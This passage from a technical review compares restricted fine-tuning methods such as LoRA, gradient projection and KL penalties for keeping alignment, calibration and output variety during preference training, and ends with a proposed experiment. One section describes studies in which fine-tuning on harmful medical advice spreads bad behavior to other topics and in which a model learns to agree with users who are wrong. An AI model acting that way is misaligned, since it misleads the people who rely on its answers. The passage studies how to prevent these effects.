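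This partial projection contributed more than the new loss. Adding it to replay raised the final score from 49.1 to 55.6, while adding only the new loss raised it to 51.8. The advantage over replay was much smaller with Mistral, at 60.1 against 59.4. All these scores measure how well the model retained preferences, so they don't show whether it kept its knowledge from pretraining.

### Adding skills without losing alignment

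In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which new training damages a model's good behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice, which can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They tried to confine the bad behavior to medicine using only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Mixing these examples into the training data, a form of replay, didn't protect the model's general behavior. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the new task. The best tradeoffs came from using DPO on the examples and from a KL penalty that kept the model's output on them close to the original model's. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, this one applied to the behavior the researchers wanted to preserve. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* recommends such a penalty on theoretical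 grounds.

In a second experiment, they trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. Some training questions included a proposed answer that was always correct, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. To prevent this, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical skill and honest disagreement, and the KL penalty was also promising. The error bars were wide, even with six runs per method, so the ranking is uncertain. O-LoRA did so poorly that the researchers left it out of their plots.

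The choice of examples limited what any method could protect. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors only when the examples were about common divisors. If factual recall behaves the same way, a developer using a KL penalty or projection would need reference questions that resemble the facts they want to preserve, and a few hundred general examples might leave much of the model's knowledge unprotected.

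## Do restricted updates keep calibration and variety?

Most tests of restricted updates measure accuracy, but a method that preserves an MMLU score may not preserve calibration or variety. No published study seems to have compared the ECE of the same model trained by DPO or RLHF with and without a restriction. A few studies have compared variety, mostly with crude measures.

### Variety under restricted preference training

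Ferrara and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. Their simulated annotators favored answers signed with certain kinds of names. Before using LoRA on a large model, they checked that an adapter behaves like full fine-tuning on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. This model initially used the different kinds of names equally often. After 1,000 steps of DPO, it gave the favored kind a probability of 0.96 with full fine-tuning and 0.95 with a rank-32 adapter. The KL divergence from the starting model was also nearly the same (0.037 and 0.038).

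With a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, the adapter learned the preference about as well as full fine-tuning did and kept almost none of the original variety. At 40 times the full fine-tuning rate, the probability rose to 0.996, so an adapter can also sharpen output more than full fine-tuning does. Each setting was run only once, but the result matches the formula for the DPO optimum, since the annotators' choices rewarded this narrowing.

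Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested two restricted forms of DPO on ordinary conversation: LoRA and their own method, RoPO. RoPO freezes each weight matrix and trains a rotation of it, plus a scaling factor for each column. The same rotation applies to every column, so columns that start 60° apart stay 60° apart. Yang and colleagues believe that the angles between columns encode knowledge, and that DPO harms the model by crowding the columns together.

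The table shows results for Mistral 7B from the 2025 version of the study, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. The win rates are against GPT-4 and are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one.

| Training | Win rate | Average answer length |
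|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5% | 790 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.7% | 1,347 |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 8.1% | 1,194 |
| IPO | 5.0% | 1,007 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2% | 962 |
| DPO with RoPO | 11.4% | 1,042 |

The researchers measured variety with Distinct-n, which is based on the number of different word sequences in a model's outputs. In the 2024 version, DPO reduced variety most, LoRA reduced it less, and IPO, with no restriction on the weights, did not reduce it. LoRA also learned the preferences less well than ordinary DPO, so its smaller loss of variety could reflect weaker learning. IPO had an even lower win rate than LoRA.

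RoPO had a higher win rate than DPO and scored about six points higher on variety. Part of the variety gap may come from length, since longer texts repeat more words and RoPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. But length can't explain everything, because RoPO's outputs were also more varied than those of the SFT model, which wrote even shorter answers. A larger problem is that Distinct-n measures only wording. In the Olmo 3 study, variety in wording rose on story prompts while variety in meaning fell by more than half. Neither version of the RoPO study reports how much answers to the same prompt differ in meaning.

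### When the loss matters more than the restriction

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), a different group from LifeAlign's, studied an extreme loss of variety in which a model repeats a single token over and over. They traced it to a shift in the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. Training adds nearly the same vector to this state at every position in both preferred and rejected answers. A preference loss compares the two answers, so a change that affects both equally has little effect on the loss. In four runs that collapsed, the shift lowered the log probability of both answers by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3.

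Limiting updates to a low rank offers little protection against one shared vector. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with SimPO, using either rank-32 LoRA or full fine-tuning at a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. After the usual amount of training, under 1% of samples from either model were repetitive or nearly empty. After three times as much, 28% were with LoRA and 80% with full fine-tuning. LoRA slowed the collapse, but neither model was usable. A reward model scored their samples higher than those from the model before SimPO only 6% and 7% of the time.

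Changing the loss made a much larger difference. With the same kind of adapter and three times the usual training, standard DPO produced 1% degenerate samples and won 66% of comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute this to how far each loss widens the gap between the two answers. The gradient of a logistic loss is almost zero once the scaled gap reaches about 5. DPO sums log probabilities over the whole answer, so with $\beta=0.1$ and 182 tokens it reaches that point at a gap of about $5/(0.1\times182)\approx0.3$ per token. SimPO averages over tokens and reaches it at about 2.4.

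These runs started from a pretrained model without SFT, and most used only one random seed. When the researchers started SimPO from an SFT model, it did not collapse in this way even with full fine-tuning. The comparison also lacks a fully fine-tuned DPO model, so we can't tell whether LoRA helps DPO.

Slocum and colleagues likewise kept the restriction fixed and changed the objective. Their DPO model, trained with LoRA, often gave the doctor in its stories the same name and gender. Soft Preference Learning, also with LoRA, produced more varied stories and better-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions. DPO with LoRA had evidently left considerable repetition and miscalibration, which changing the objective reduced.

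In supervised training, LoRA preserved more variety than full fine-tuning by one measure. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each HumanEval problem from models trained on code and counted the distinct ones. The pretrained model gave the most distinct answers, the fully fine-tuned model gave the fewest, and LoRA fell in between. The order was the same among correct and incorrect answers, so LoRA's extra variety didn't come only from mistakes. But the count treats two programs as different if they differ by a single character, and a model that had simply changed less during training would also fall in between.

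### Calibration after supervised training

The calibration studies closest to preference training used LoRA but didn't compare it with unrestricted updates. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) used rank-8 adapters in all its own SFT and PPO runs to avoid overfitting. Zhu and colleagues also ran PPO only with LoRA.

In SFT, LLaMA 7B was better calibrated with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on all three tests. Further passes over the data raised the ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA, while calibration got visibly worse with full fine-tuning. LoRA's learning rate was 15 times higher, so a low rate is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the adapters covered only part of the attention layers, so the benefit may come from not updating the feed-forward layers.

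Results for small classifiers are mixed. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentence-classification tasks. The table gives the ECE and its variation between runs for the five tasks with complete figures.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.120 ± 0.025 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.035 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.001 |
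| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.072 ± 0.002 | 0.036 ± 0.011 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.088 ± 0.012 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 0.104 ± 0.045 | 0.124 ± 0.007 |

Only the QNLI difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The fully fine-tuned model got 7.4% of QNLI questions wrong and had an ECE of 7.2 points, so it must have been almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. LoRA was slightly more accurate and had half the ECE.

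Trojan and Gebala also tried a tighter restriction. They used a second network to generate the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$, and in some runs they fixed $A$ at random values so that only $B$ could adapt. With a small transformer as the generator, fixing $A$ lowered the ECE from 0.119 to 0.100 on CoLA and from 0.040 to 0.028 on SST-2, but the CoLA score fell from 64.4 to 60.7 and SST-2 accuracy fell by 0.2 points. With a simpler generator, fixing $A$ made both calibration and task scores worse. Longer training worsened calibration in every version, even while task scores were still rising, so stopping earlier might have given the same tradeoff as fixing $A$.

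### An ECE that points the wrong way

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, appears to find that LoRA makes calibration much worse. RoBERTa learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reported ECE was 0.018 with full fine-tuning and about 0.15 with LoRA. But these figures can't describe performance on new examples. The ECE averages the absolute gaps in each bin, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap:

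$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\big|\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}\big|.$$

The next table applies this to the run for which Steele reports calibration.

| Training | Average confidence | Validation accuracy | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.667 | 0.29 | 0.018 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.19 | 0.149 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.76 | 0.541 | 0.22 | 0.152 |

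In every row, the reported ECE is smaller than the gap. The confidence and ECE figures therefore almost certainly come from the training examples, which the study tracked throughout. The fully fine-tuned model had largely memorized those examples, so its high confidence was justified only on them.

If confidence is about as high on new examples as on the training examples, all three models are overconfident, and the fully fine-tuned one is the worst. LoRA's calibration error on the training examples is probably overconfidence too. The rank-4 model would need a training accuracy of about 91% to be underconfident by 0.15, which is implausible given that it scored 54% on validation.

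Much of LoRA's lower confidence may come from having learned less, so the study isn't a clear success for LoRA. All the methods used the same learning rate, which was probably too low for the adapters, and LoRA's validation accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower.

Steele's results on contested examples may matter more for preference data. Each example had labels from 100 people. On the examples where they disagreed most, loss rose during LoRA training in all six models tested, but fell during full fine-tuning in the four models also trained that way. The adapters seem to have learned the clear cases at the expense of the contested ones. If the same happens with preference pairs, a low rank would do harm on the pairs where the model most needs to remain uncertain.

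### Why classifiers may not predict preference training

A classifier trained with cross-entropy and tested on the same task becomes overconfident mainly by fitting its training examples too closely, because cross-entropy itself favors calibration. A restriction that makes memorizing harder can therefore improve calibration and sometimes accuracy.

The DPO loss favors sharp output on the training prompts, so the relevant test is whether restricted updates reduce overconfidence on other questions, such as exam questions. The RoBERTa results are not evidence either way, because the researchers tested calibration only on the task the model was learning.

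Zhu's comparison is closer because it included tests on tasks outside the training data. But SFT raises the probability of one given answer, while DPO widens the gap between two answers, so they could spread overconfidence to other questions in different ways.

### Prevented interference or half-learned preferences

A restricted model could therefore be better calibrated because the restriction kept the update from affecting unrelated questions, or because the model only partly learned the preferences. How much variety partial learning preserves depends on the size of the majority, because the loss acts on log odds. In the earlier example of a 70% majority at $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.98%. A model that moves only half as far in log odds still gives it 98.6%, so nearly all the variety is gone. With a 55% majority, the optimum is 88% and the halfway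 point is 73%, so partial learning preserves noticeably more variety.

Half-learning could help calibration more. In the earlier example, training raises a model's confidence on a question from 60% to 95% while its accuracy stays at 60%. If confidence rises only halfway in log odds, it reaches 84%, and the error is 24 points instead of 35. A study might credit the restricted update with protecting calibration, although stopping full fine-tuning early would have done the same.

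Win rate alone may not reveal the difference, because a model that gives the preferred answer 98.6% of the time will win about as often as one that gives it 99.98%. Researchers should also record the gap in log probability between preferred and rejected answers on new pairs, along with the KL divergence.

### An experiment to separate them

A test of whether restricted updates preserve calibration or variety needs a starting model that still has that property. The SFT version of Mistral 7B in Nakkiran's study is a good candidate for testing calibration, because it lost its calibration only during DPO. For variety, the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct would be better than that of Olmo 3 Think, because Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think checkpoint had little variety left for DPO to remove.

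From each checkpoint, researchers would run DPO on the same data with the same $\beta$, using:

- full fine-tuning, including runs with a larger $\beta$
- LoRA at several ranks, in all layers and in the attention layers alone
- projection away from the dominant directions of the weights
- projection away from the inputs of a set of factual questions
- projection away from the same number of random directions, as a control.

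Each method needs its own learning-rate search and frequent checkpoints so that methods can be compared at equal win rate and similar answer length. The win rate should come from judging new answers, not from checking whether the model ranks existing pairs correctly. Across 17 runs in the *ECHO* study, models that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce samples that a reward model preferred less often (rank correlation −0.78).

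If a restriction only slows learning, full fine-tuning stopped at the same win rate should match the restricted model on every measure. If it prevents interference, the restricted model should have a lower ECE on exam questions and more variety on unrelated prompts than the unrestricted model, but be about as sharp on prompts like those raters judged. An advantage over the random projection would show that the choice of directions matters.

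Researchers should compute ECE before and after temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on separate questions. This single-number correction removed around half of the error in the models Xiao and colleagues tested. If the restricted model's advantage disappears after scaling, the restriction prevented only miscalibration that scaling could have corrected. AUROC would show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

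Stated confidence would be a useful check on whether restricted and unrestricted models with the same measured win rate are really matched. Reward models tend to favor confident answers, so if the restricted model states lower confidence, it may have learned less of the reward.

To measure variety, researchers could sample 16 answers per prompt and compare their meanings, as the Olmo study did. They would also need to judge the answers' quality, because some SimPO models in *ECHO* wrote strings of unrelated words, which most variety scores would rate highly. On surveys and other tasks with human answers, the target should be the human level of variety, which Skobelev and colleagues used, rather than the maximum.

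The experiment would need several runs per method, because RoBERTa's ECE varied by up to 0.045 between runs of the same method. It would also need a large question set. On 2,000 questions with 62% accuracy, the sampling error in accuracy alone is about 1.1 points, so a one-point difference in ECE would be weak evidence that the methods differ.
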